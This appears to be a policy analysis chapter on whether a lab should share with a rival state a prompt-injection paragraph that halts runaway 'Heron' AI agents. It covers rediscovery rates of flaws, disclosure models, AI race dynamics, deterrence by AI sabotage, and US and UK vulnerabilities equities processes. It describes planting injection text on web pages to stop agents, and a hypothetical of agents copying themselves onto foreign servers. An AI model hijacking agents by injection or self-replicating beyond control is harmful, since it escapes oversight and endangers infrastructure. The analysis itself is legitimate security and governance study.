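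In an April 2013 document, the NSA wrote that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". It noted that Iran had destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in August 2012, four months after a similar attack on Iran's own oil industry. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave the document to reporters, and Meister reproduces some of its text in *Wie man in den Wald ruft*.

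That passage contains no claim that Iran reused anyone's code. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) goes further, describing an American worry that Iran had studied and replicated Western methods. Iran may have learned only that wiping an oil company's computers does great damage, and learning that takes no technical analysis. American officials still treated exposed tools as a loss. TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) notes that the United States and Britain worked together to contain the damage when Iran discovered some of their tools.

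A holder that refuses to share a stop method may therefore still reveal it by using it. If the Heron laboratory stopped the runaway agents itself, by putting its paragraph on web pages the agents were likely to read, the rival's engineers could find the paragraph in the agents' logs. They could copy it as APT31 copied EpMe, without knowing why it worked.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

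The rival may rediscover a method even if nobody shares, patches or uses it. Two studies from 2017 give the best-known estimates of how often such rediscovery happens in ordinary software.

Ablon and Bogart measured what share of the flaws behind BUSBY's private exploits became public because outsiders had found them. It was 5.76% in the median one-year period, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

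Herr, Schneier and Morris found a higher rate. In the abstract of their first version, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), they estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. Three months later, in *Taking Stock* (2017), they lowered the overall figure to 12.7% after finding that some apparent duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The corrected rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system.

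The studies counted different events. Herr and colleagues looked at about 2,700 serious flaws, mostly in open-source software, and counted those that two separate parties had reported to the maker. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that a skilled team had chosen to exploit, about 60% of them in closed-source products, and counted those that later became publicly known. Flaws that such a team selects may be harder to find than the average serious flaw.

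The gap is also smaller than the headline figures suggest. In a separate calculation, Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit's flaws stay secret for 6.9 years on average, assuming a constant risk of discovery. That implies a risk of about 13.5% a year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)), close to the corrected figure of Herr and colleagues. Ablon and Bogart's two results probably differ because the lifespan calculation covered only the 127 exploits whose status and dates were clear, while the yearly count also included uncertain cases and exploits that later software changes had disabled. For a holder estimating how long a live secret will last, 13.5% seems the better guide.

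Neither team could count discoveries that nobody reported, and a state that finds a useful flaw may well keep it secret. Herr and colleagues also stopped counting once the maker had released a patch. Both limits make the measured rate of rediscovery lower than the true rate. But researchers who read about a flaw often search the same part of a program for more, so some duplicates in the data were not fully independent finds.

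A high rate of rediscovery weakens the case for secrecy. The holder's advantage will not last long, so sharing the method gives away less. The holder's own systems also remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw, and the maker cannot repair it if the holder has told nobody. At a rediscovery rate of 5.76% a year, a secret has an 84% chance of lasting three years. At 13.5% the chance is 65%, and at Android's rate, if it stayed constant, it would be 48%.

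But a high annual rediscovery rate doesn't help a rival much in an emergency. Even with Android, outsiders had rediscovered only 13.9% of the flaws a month after the first report. If Heron agents are spreading through an electricity grid tonight, the rival probably cannot find its own remedy in time, even if the holder would lose little by sharing one.

### AI systems that find the same flaws

Ablon and Bogart suggested that separate researchers might find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones, if they used the same techniques. AI makes this more likely, because researchers in many countries can now use the same models.

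In April 2026 Anthropic described flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in widely used software. David and Gervais took six flaws that they could link to Mythos and gave three other models the files containing them, with three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The models often settled on another plausible weakness in the same file.

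This probably understates what a determined rival could do. Each stage of an attempt lasted at most 15 minutes, and the Claude model's listed identifier dates from May 2025. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports that models short of the frontier could rediscover most of the real AI-found flaws in its collection, but only over multiple runs. Each model found about 12 to 20 more flaws in four passes than in one, and dividing the passes among different models found even more, because the models tended to miss different flaws.

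Both experiments supplied the vulnerable files, so they are a better measure of what a rival could do with a warning that named the location than of what it would find unaided. For a rival with plenty of computing power, such a warning may be nearly as useful as a full description.

A lead in AI models can also disappear quickly. *SoK* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built exploits for browser engine flaws at a rate close to that of Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 was released in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A holder whose secret depends on having a better model than its rival should probably plan for that lead to last months.

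Prompt injections are in one sense easier to rediscover than software flaws, because the rival can use any text that has the same effect as the laboratory's paragraph. Given how easily Kurakin and colleagues' agents hijacked open-weight models, a capable rival could probably find its own way to halt Heron.

### Estimating the head start

The head start is the time the rival would need alone minus the time it would need with the holder's help.

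1. Write down exactly what the rival would receive. A one-sentence warning, a patch and a working exploit each need a separate estimate.
2. Give that material to a test team that knows nothing else about the method, along with AI models the rival can obtain. Time how long the team takes to build an attack on a copy of the holder's systems.
3. Give a second team the same models but only public information, and count any method that has the same effect. Use several models and many runs, since a single run misses too much.
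4. Shorten both times if the rival has better models, more computing power or more experienced people than the test teams. If someone has already used the method where the rival could record it, assume that the rival may have it now.
5. Work out how long the holder needs to protect its own systems. A head start matters less once the attack no longer works on them.

Suppose the rival could attack after S days with help and after A days alone, and the holder needs P days to protect itself. Sharing then adds max(0, P − S) − max(0, P − A) days on which the rival could attack successfully. The numbers below are invented.

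| What the laboratory shares | S | A | P | Extra days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paragraph, when the rival is far behind | 2 | 120 | 30 | 28 |
| The paragraph, when the rival is close | 2 | 14 | 30 | 12 |
| The paragraph, when no reliable protection exists | 2 | 120 | None | 118 |
| A vague warning | 40 | 120 | 30 | 0 |

The case with no reliable protection may be the most realistic for prompt injection, because training has only partly removed the weakness. The holder should run the calculation with both the shortest and longest plausible times, since test teams can only approximate the abilities of a foreign intelligence service.

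Some events should prompt a new estimate. If an outside researcher reports the same flaw, or the rival's agents start ignoring the paragraph, the rival is probably closer than the holder thought. The tests should also be repeated when a stronger open-weight model is released. If a similar paragraph turns up somewhere unexpected, its incidental wording may show whether someone copied the original or found it independently, much as the meaningless string in Jian pointed to EpMe as its source.

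The absence of attacks is poor evidence that the rival lacks the method. APT31 had been using the Jian exploit for about two years when Microsoft patched the flaw in 2017, and Check Point did not publish the link to the Equation Group until 2021.

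## Weighing sharing against withholding

The holder has to weigh the rival's head start against an estimate of how much harm sharing would prevent. Scholars of computer security, nuclear proliferation and arms races have modelled parts of this comparison, but none of them had a rival's runaway AI agents in mind, so the Heron laboratory has to combine their results.

### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

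*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) reconciles the computer security experts' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" by separating two effects of disclosure. Disclosure may tip attackers off to a vulnerability they would otherwise have missed, and it may teach defenders how to fix the vulnerability or alert more of them to it. Each effect can be small or large, which gives four cases.

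| | Small help to defenders | Large help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Small help to attackers | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: disclosure improves security |
| Large help to attackers | Military: secrecy improves security | Information sharing: disclosure cuts both ways |

The Heron paragraph belongs in the information-sharing case, because it halts either side's agents. Chain-of-thought monitoring is closer to the open-source case.

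Swire also explains why secrecy protects software less well than it protects a military base. A hidden defence works best the first time someone attacks, but people can easily attack a firewall or a mass-market program many times and learn from every attempt. An open-weight model is an extreme example, because the rival can test its own copy of Heron in private as often as it likes.

Secrecy is more useful to an army, which knows who its defenders are and can order them to improve their defences. Disclosure does more good when a system has many users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or make them act. Heron's users are scattered in this way, which is a good reason to publish a patch but a weaker reason to publish the paragraph, since most users need protection from the paragraph.

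In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) praised the model but noted that it ranks its factors as high or low, without numbers. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. In reply, Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate. A holder's timed tests would make the estimate less rough.

Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), ask a similar question about publishing AI research. Their answer depends on, among other things, whether adequate defences are possible and whether people outside the research community would discover the knowledge anyway. They accept that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders but warn against assuming the same for AI research. The warning matters for stop methods because developers can usually patch a software flaw but have only partly fixed prompt injection, which a stop method might use.

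Research on security flaws also supports telling a rival privately rather than publishing the method. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that became fully public with those on flaws disclosed only to a limited group. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack. These findings don't show that a private transfer to a rival is safe, because limited disclosure normally aims to inform defenders, and a rival state may be both a defender and an attacker.

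### What a secret exploit is worth to its holder

A holder that shares an exploit may lose the use of it, because the rival can then protect itself. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) offers a way to value that loss. Its model is about when to use an exploit, not whether to share it, but both choices put a secret at risk.

They assume that the holder knows what is at stake today and knows how often larger or smaller stakes arise, but not when. They describe an exploit by two probabilities. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder leaves it alone. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it now. The holder picks a threshold and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. If u is the chance of that happening in a given year, G the average gain when it does, and w the discount on gains a year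 away, the exploit's value V satisfies

V = u(G + wSV) + (1 − u)wPV

which gives

V = uG / [1 − wP + uw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the discount is 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of surviving. If persistence is only 0.1, the holder should use the exploit at once, however low the stakes, because it will probably be gone next year. At a persistence of 0.8, the best policy is to wait for a 3 or higher, and the exploit is worth 5.77. At a persistence of 1, the best policy is to wait for a 4 or higher, and the value rises to 7.69.

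Greater stealth, by contrast, favours earlier use, because a holder that can use an exploit without losing it has little reason to wait. Rare but enormous stakes favour waiting. For example, if the six outcomes are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and persistence is again 0.8, the best threshold under the formula is the fourth outcome rather than the third.

Persistence is the hardest input to judge. Axelrod and Iliev cited a finding that outsiders had rediscovered only 3% to 5% of certain browser flaws over three years, which puts persistence close to 1. Herr and colleagues later estimated a rate of 10.8% a year for Chrome, which would put it nearer 0.89. Persistence may be far lower for an injection that halts an open-weight model. The Heron laboratory should therefore not value its paragraph as if it could keep the secret for a decade. An electricity grid full of runaway agents is the kind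 of rare event that justifies giving up the secret.

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, shows that such a valuation can miss some consequences of an attack. The worm relied on four zero-days, so it probably had low persistence, though its designers took great care to make it stealthy. With so much at stake, the model predicts early use, which apparently happened. But the worm spread beyond its target. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the attackers may have given too little weight to breaking a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer and to alerting operators of critical infrastructure elsewhere to the danger.

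The model also counts only the holder's gains from attacking. It leaves out the benefit of averting a disaster in the rival's country and the possibility that the holder's own systems have the same flaw. Both omissions make keeping the secret look better than it is.

### Helping a rival that already has the technology

Withholding help can make a rival more dangerous. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, observe that denying countries critical nuclear materials makes those that defy the ban more likely to build unsafe arsenals. They compare three options for the United States. It can uphold the ban and hope that such a country gives up its weapons, attack before the country becomes a nuclear power, or accept the weapons and help make them safe.

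In their models, the right choice depends on whether the United States is a purist or a pragmatist about proliferation. It also depends on the other country's size, affinity with the United States and tolerance for risk, and on how far that country has got, from not yet having a weapon to full deployment.

On that last scale, the rival in the Heron case has reached full deployment. Heron agents already run its ports and grid, so refusing to help cannot prevent it from getting the technology. This makes assistance more attractive than if the rival were still deciding whether to adopt AI agents. The analogy is imperfect, because no international rule forbids Heron and anyone can download it.

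Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy, such as North Korea, as a player in a signalling game, in which each side acts partly to influence what the other believes about it. North Korea wants the United States never to attack, whatever kind of opponent the United States is, and the United States wants North Korea never to deploy, whatever kind of state North Korea is. Each side therefore has a reason to misrepresent itself. A rival's plea for a stop method is similarly weak evidence of how it will use one, so the laboratory should look for signs of the emergency that the rival could not easily fake, such as copies of the rival's AI agents arriving on foreign servers.

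### When a remedy encourages more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), is about risk compensation. It models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time, and in each period it can wait, deploy a modest version it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A disaster gives each side a payoff of −1, winning gives 0 and losing gives −e, where e measures the enmity between them. Since e is less than 1, both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

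In this model, a safety improvement lowers the chance of disaster from any given deployment, but it may also lead a cautious state to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. In one example with low enmity, both sides can refrain from deploying the most powerful version when it carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, they always deploy it. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would reduce the danger, because both sides would already be deploying the most powerful version they had.

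Making a dangerous technology safer is more likely to reduce the total risk when the states involved are bitter rivals. Such states are more willing to deploy it in the first place, so a safety improvement is less likely to change their behaviour. Between states on better terms, a small improvement is more likely to backfire. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they are good enough to reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

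A hostile rival is less likely than a friendlier one to respond to being given a stop method by taking more risks, but it is more likely to turn the method against the state that shared it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh that supports parts of this account. In the model, two firms share the risk of a disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to slow down together. Neither model measures how much more a real government would deploy after receiving a remedy, so the size of the effect is unknown.

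A state's place in the race can also affect how much risk it takes. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable state that is behind a bitter enemy cuts corners because it sees no other way to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. They were volunteers playing a simplified game, not governments, but the result is a reason to doubt that a rival kept behind will always be careful.

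A holder might try to limit risk compensation by attaching a condition to the method. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. Such a pact can enforce itself because each side loses by breaking it. When being first brings large rewards, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the states is moderate. It also relies on a continuing supply of discoveries, and a rival that already has the Heron paragraph has nothing more to receive.

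### A worked calculation

The Heron laboratory can put the main considerations into one sum. All the numbers here are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Harm if nobody stops the runaway agents | 100 |
| q | Chance that the rival stops them without help | 0.3 |
| s | Chance that the shared method works, if the rival could not have stopped them alone | 0.6 |
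| r | Chance that the rival would find the attack anyway | 0.4 |
| m | Chance that the rival misuses the method once it has it | 0.5 |
| E | Harm to the holder's systems if the rival does misuse it | 80 |

Sharing prevents harm only if the rival would have failed alone and the method works, so the expected benefit is (1 − q)sH, or 0.7 × 0.6 × 100 = 42. Sharing does extra damage only if the rival would not otherwise have found the attack and then misuses it, so the expected extra damage is (1 − r)mE, or 0.6 × 0.5 × 80 = 24. The net expected benefit of sharing is 18.

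The laboratory can increase the advantage of sharing by protecting its own agents before it sends anything. If that reduces E from 80 to 15, the expected harm from sharing falls to 4.5 and the advantage rises to 37.5. But the dangerous agents continue to do damage while the laboratory works. Protection prevents 19.5 units of expected harm, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 19.5 of the 42 units of benefit, or about 46%. If the dangerous agents are spreading by the hour, the laboratory might do better to take its own Heron systems offline for a few days and send the paragraph at once.

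Some inputs matter more than others. With the other inputs unchanged, the harm from sharing equals the benefit only when E reaches 140. Even if the rival had no chance of finding the attack alone, the harm would be 40, slightly less than the benefit. But if the rival's own chance of stopping the agents were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the benefit would fall to 24 and sharing would lose its advantage. The laboratory should therefore put as much effort into finding out whether the rival needs help as into guessing how the rival would misuse the method.

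To include risk compensation, suppose the rival responds by deploying k times as many agents and the expected harm grows in proportion. Without the method, the expected harm is (1 − q)H = 70. The method fails 40% of the time, so with no extra deployment it reduces the expected harm to 70 × 0.4 = 28. With extra deployment, the expected harm is 28k and the benefit of sharing falls to 70 − 28k. If the expected loss from sharing is 24, it outweighs the benefit once k exceeds about 1.64. If the laboratory has protected itself first and the expected loss is 4.5, sharing remains worthwhile until k reaches about 2.34.

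The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at once | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| Protect the holder's systems first, with no loss from delay | 42 | 4.5 | 37.5 |
| Rival deploys 1.5 times as many agents | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| Rival deploys twice as many agents | 14 | 24 | −10 |
| Holder counts only half of the harm | 21 | 24 | −3 |

The last row raises a moral and political question that testing can't settle, which is how much harm in the rival's country should count. The sum gives a blackout there the same weight as one at home. A government that cares only about its own citizens would count only the harm that crosses the border, and at these numbers it would refuse to share if that harm were less than about 57% of the total. A company might weigh foreign harm differently from its government and so reach a different answer.

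### What the calculation leaves out

Third countries are the largest omission. They may suffer from the runaway agents, and if they use Heron, the rival could use the paragraph against them too. Suppose other countries would lose 50 units to the runaway agents and 200 to misuse of the method. With the same probabilities, the expected benefit rises to 0.42 × 150 = 63 and the expected harm to 0.3 × 280 = 84. Counting other countries therefore makes the transfer do more harm than good, though it looked good for the two states involved. The other countries have had no warning and have taken no precautions, which is a reason to tell them before the rival or at the same time.

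The sum also treats its probabilities as independent, but some clearly aren't. A method that works well on the rival's Heron agents will probably work well on the laboratory's, so s and E tend to rise together. A rival with skilled researchers has a higher q and a higher r, which reduces both the benefit and the harm of sharing. Misuse may be less likely while the rival is dealing with its emergency and more likely a year later, when the laboratory may have better defences.

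The sum also leaves out some alternatives to sharing. The laboratory could use the paragraph against the runaway agents itself, without telling the rival. That might stop them sooner, but it could still reveal the paragraph, and the rival government may conclude that it is under attack if a foreign command shuts down its grid software. The laboratory could also send only a warning, which would be less likely to work but also less likely to be misused.

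Some consequences last longer than the emergency. If the laboratory shares the method, the rival might later return the favour or pass the method to a third party. If the laboratory withholds it and the rival later finds out, the rival will have little reason to warn the laboratory about anything. The laboratory can count these as benefits and costs, though any figures would be mostly guesswork.

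### Which safety knowledge rivals could share

Most policy proposals concern ordinary cooperation rather than an emergency, and they tend to favour sharing knowledge that reveals little sensitive information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of work for four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, advance the rival's in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

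| Area | Example | A danger they identify | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | A hidden backdoor could let one side feign compliance | Well suited |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | A state may steer the rules to its own advantage | Well suited |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and testing software | Either side could put them to harmful use | More difficult |
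| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance may also improve it | More difficult |

A stop method fits none of these areas neatly. It would probably not make anyone's AI much more capable, but sharing an exploit that also works on the holder's systems exposes sensitive information and creates an obvious opportunity for harm. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could share techniques that reliably keep AI systems from copying themselves without approval, if the techniques lower the overall risk to the world and reveal nothing sensitive. The Heron paragraph might meet the first condition but fails the second. Bucknall and colleagues chose to examine the risks of cooperation and not its specific benefits, however, so their ranking cannot show whether a dangerous transfer is worth making when a grid is failing.

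RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more wary of technical help. It argues that many safety techniques also make AI systems more useful. For example, a test of whether a model can assist with hacking could help a developer train it to hack. The paper also warns of risk compensation, since better "seatbelts and brakes" might let Chinese organisations move faster and put systems that are safer but still unreliable into military use. It prefers discussions of risk management, thresholds for dangerous behaviour and incident reporting. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

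RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. It accepts that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That reply is stronger for a technique that improves AI systems than for a stop method, because a few months' delay in a rival's ability to halt runaway agents could do great harm to everyone, not just weaken the rival's competitive position. RAND also recommends regular contact between experts now, since later cooperation may depend on it, and this advice applies more directly to emergencies.

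After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an official US-China dialogue on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a regular exchange of technical practices rather than a negotiation. Each side would explain how it tests models for dangerous abilities and keeps them within safe environments, without making its precautions conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They also suggest that each side might promise to contact the other about urgent developments between meetings, which is the channel the Heron laboratory would need.

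Others expect more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would place modest constraints on both countries' AI, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes a mechanism for managing crises. MacCarthy and Schonander, who cite both men, consider these ideas too ambitious for now. Their caution makes sense for arms control, which needs trust that does not yet exist. It is less persuasive about crisis management, because a runaway system could emerge before that trust develops, and neither government would have to limit its own AI to adopt a basic procedure for sending and confirming a warning.

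Some people reject cooperation on AI with a rival because they consider the risk to national security unacceptable. Stop methods are a good example of that risk, because a holder that sends a paragraph of text cannot take it back or check a promise to use it only for defence. In practice, Anthropic included no Chinese institutions when it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos to strengthen their defences, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request. Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

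But a state can refuse to share exploits or powerful models and still share warnings. McGuire wants tighter export controls to preserve as large an American lead as possible, and still supports narrow talks with China on AI safety. Someone who rejects even a one-sentence warning has to believe either that it would teach the rival something dangerous or that an accident there will stay within the rival's borders. The second is hard to believe when agents are already copying themselves onto servers abroad.

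### Keeping a stop method as a deterrent

There is also a strategic argument for silence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI by threatening to sabotage such attempts. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. The paper argues that sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers already deter one another in this way.

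By extension, a holder might want to keep any method that can halt a rival's AI to itself. A rival that received the method could study it and build a defence, and would then have one less reason to hold back. In the calculation above, the holder would add the value of the lost deterrent to the harm from sharing. At the original numbers, it would withhold the method if that value were more than 18.

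A secret method is a poor deterrent because a rival cannot fear what it does not know about. If the holder demonstrates the method to make its threat believable, the rival can start working on a defence. Any single method is also less valuable if sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe, because a state that shares one method still has others, including some that no software patch can prevent.

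The agents in the Heron case also run ports and an electricity grid and are not part of a bid for world dominance, so a threat to switch them off would be a threat against civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a state that accidentally loses control of its AI endangers every other state. Deterrence works on governments that can choose to hold back, but the rival's government can no longer restrain its runaway agents. The case for keeping a stop method secret is much stronger when the method can halt the training of a rival's most advanced models and nothing is yet out of control.

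## How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

Intelligence agencies face much the same choice as the Heron laboratory when they find a flaw in software that friends and enemies both use. If they tell the maker, it can write a patch that protects everyone, including the people they spy on. If they stay silent, they can use the flaw, but their own citizens remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. The United States and Britain each have an equities process, a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for government use.

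### The American process

The United States created its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and kept its existence secret until 2014. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a charter the White House published on 15 November 2017, sets the current rules. It favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

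A flaw qualifies for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The review then runs as follows.

1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to the secretariat, a role the NSA fills, and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Those agencies have five business days to say whether they have a stake in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation.
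4. Agencies that disagree have seven more business days to look for a compromise. If they find none, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
5. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to withhold, the board looks at the flaw again every year until someone discloses or patches it.

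If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are already exploiting a withheld flaw, the board's members have one business day to reconsider.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: the CIA, the budget office, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA and Cyber Command, which carry out hacking operations, take part through the Defense Department. No company or member of the public has a seat.

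The charter sorts the considerations into four groups, without giving any of them a weight.

| Group | What the agencies consider | In the Heron case |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | How widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether a patch would reach users | Many countries use Heron, and a patch cannot reach the runaway copies |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations | How useful the flaw is, and whether the government has other ways to get the same result | The paragraph could switch off a rival's agents, but a different injection might do so too |
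| Commerce | Harm to relations with industry if companies learned that the government had known | Heron's developer might stop cooperating |
| International partnerships | Harm to relations with other countries if they learned the same thing | The rival might discover that its neighbour had stayed silent while its grid failed |

The first row is hard to fill in. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, said in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many flaws. It may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but not how many other firms have built that code into medical devices or banking machines. The developer of an open-weight model may not even know who its direct users are.

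The board can also choose something between full disclosure and silence. It can inform only selected organisations, limit how the government uses the flaw, or let the maker find out indirectly.

Some flaws are exempt from the board's review. Zero Day lists two kinds: flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement, and flaws that a foreign government supplied under a memorandum of understanding. The agency must still report these flaws to the board's chair. The process is policy rather than law, except for the duty to report to Congress, so a president can change it.

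### The British process

GCHQ (2018), Britain's signals intelligence agency, first described its process publicly a year after the American charter. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes the bodies involved. A technical panel of experts examines each flaw. Above it is an Equity Board, whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks. The NCSC's chief executive chairs an Oversight Committee, which checks that the process is working and can take over difficult cases. The Commissioner's office (IPCO), which oversees the British agencies' use of surveillance powers, sent observers to an Equity Board meeting in 2019.

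Defenders chair the British process, while an agency that both attacks and defends runs the secretariat of the American one. But the American board also includes departments responsible for trade, energy and diplomacy. In Britain, almost everyone who decides seems to come from the intelligence community, according to *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies. The group wanted seats for industry and non-governmental organisations.

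Both countries favour disclosure by default and review a decision to withhold within a year. In IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave two reasons for withholding a flaw: an overriding intelligence case, and the risk that disclosure would make the product's users less safe. The second reason could easily apply to a stop method. GCHQ also ensures a fix is available before any flaw becomes public, according to a statement in Punchline Gloucester's *GCHQ doesn't always tell companies about vulnerable software*.

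### What the published figures leave out

The American government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in the fiscal year ending in September 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws it had reconsidered from earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. This appears to be the only annual count the office has made public, although the law requires one every year.

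The page doesn't show how many flaws the government kept. Officials had earlier said they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was still true in 2023, and the 39 are the right figure to compare, the board withheld about four at most. But the percentage gives the same weight to a minor flaw in an obscure program as to one that lets an attacker into every Windows computer, and it leaves out the exempt flaws. The U.S. Code requires a count of those too, in a classified report that only Congress's intelligence committees receive.

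The law also requires the public page to show how many disclosed flaws the makers later patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect that number. This is a serious gap, because a flaw the government has disclosed but nobody has patched may be more dangerous than a secret one.

The board had voted at least once to keep each of the 10 reconsidered flaws before it changed its mind. If it did so because other hackers had started using them, the public would have a rare measure of how often government secrets leak or get rediscovered. Zero Day notes that the reason is unknown, as is how long the government had held the flaws.

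Britain has published even fewer figures. GCHQ mentioned that Microsoft had ranked the NCSC among its top five finders of flaws in early 2018. This shows that Britain discloses some serious flaws, but not what share it keeps secret.

### EternalBlue

The best-known case of a government losing control of a flaw it had kept secret is EternalBlue, the NSA exploit in the Shadow Brokers' collection. The exploit used a flaw in Windows' network file-sharing software and let an attacker take over a computer without its owner clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that some officials had wondered early on whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

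| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers begin publishing stolen NSA tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch, reportedly after a warning from the NSA |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, uses EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries |
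| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, which destroys data, uses it to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world |

The American government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. Two of the states the NSA most wanted to spy on had therefore used the agency's own exploit, and much of the damage fell on bystanders such as English hospitals.

Many critics concluded that the NSA should have told Microsoft years earlier. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* lists this criticism among the reasons the White House published the 2017 charter. The dates partly support the critics. If the Post is right, the NSA first chose to keep the flaw when the equities process hardly existed outside the agency, so the agency that benefited from the secret was probably the only one that reviewed the decision. Michael Daniel, who advised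 President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 the NSA reviewed flaws internally and did not bring them to the National Security Council.

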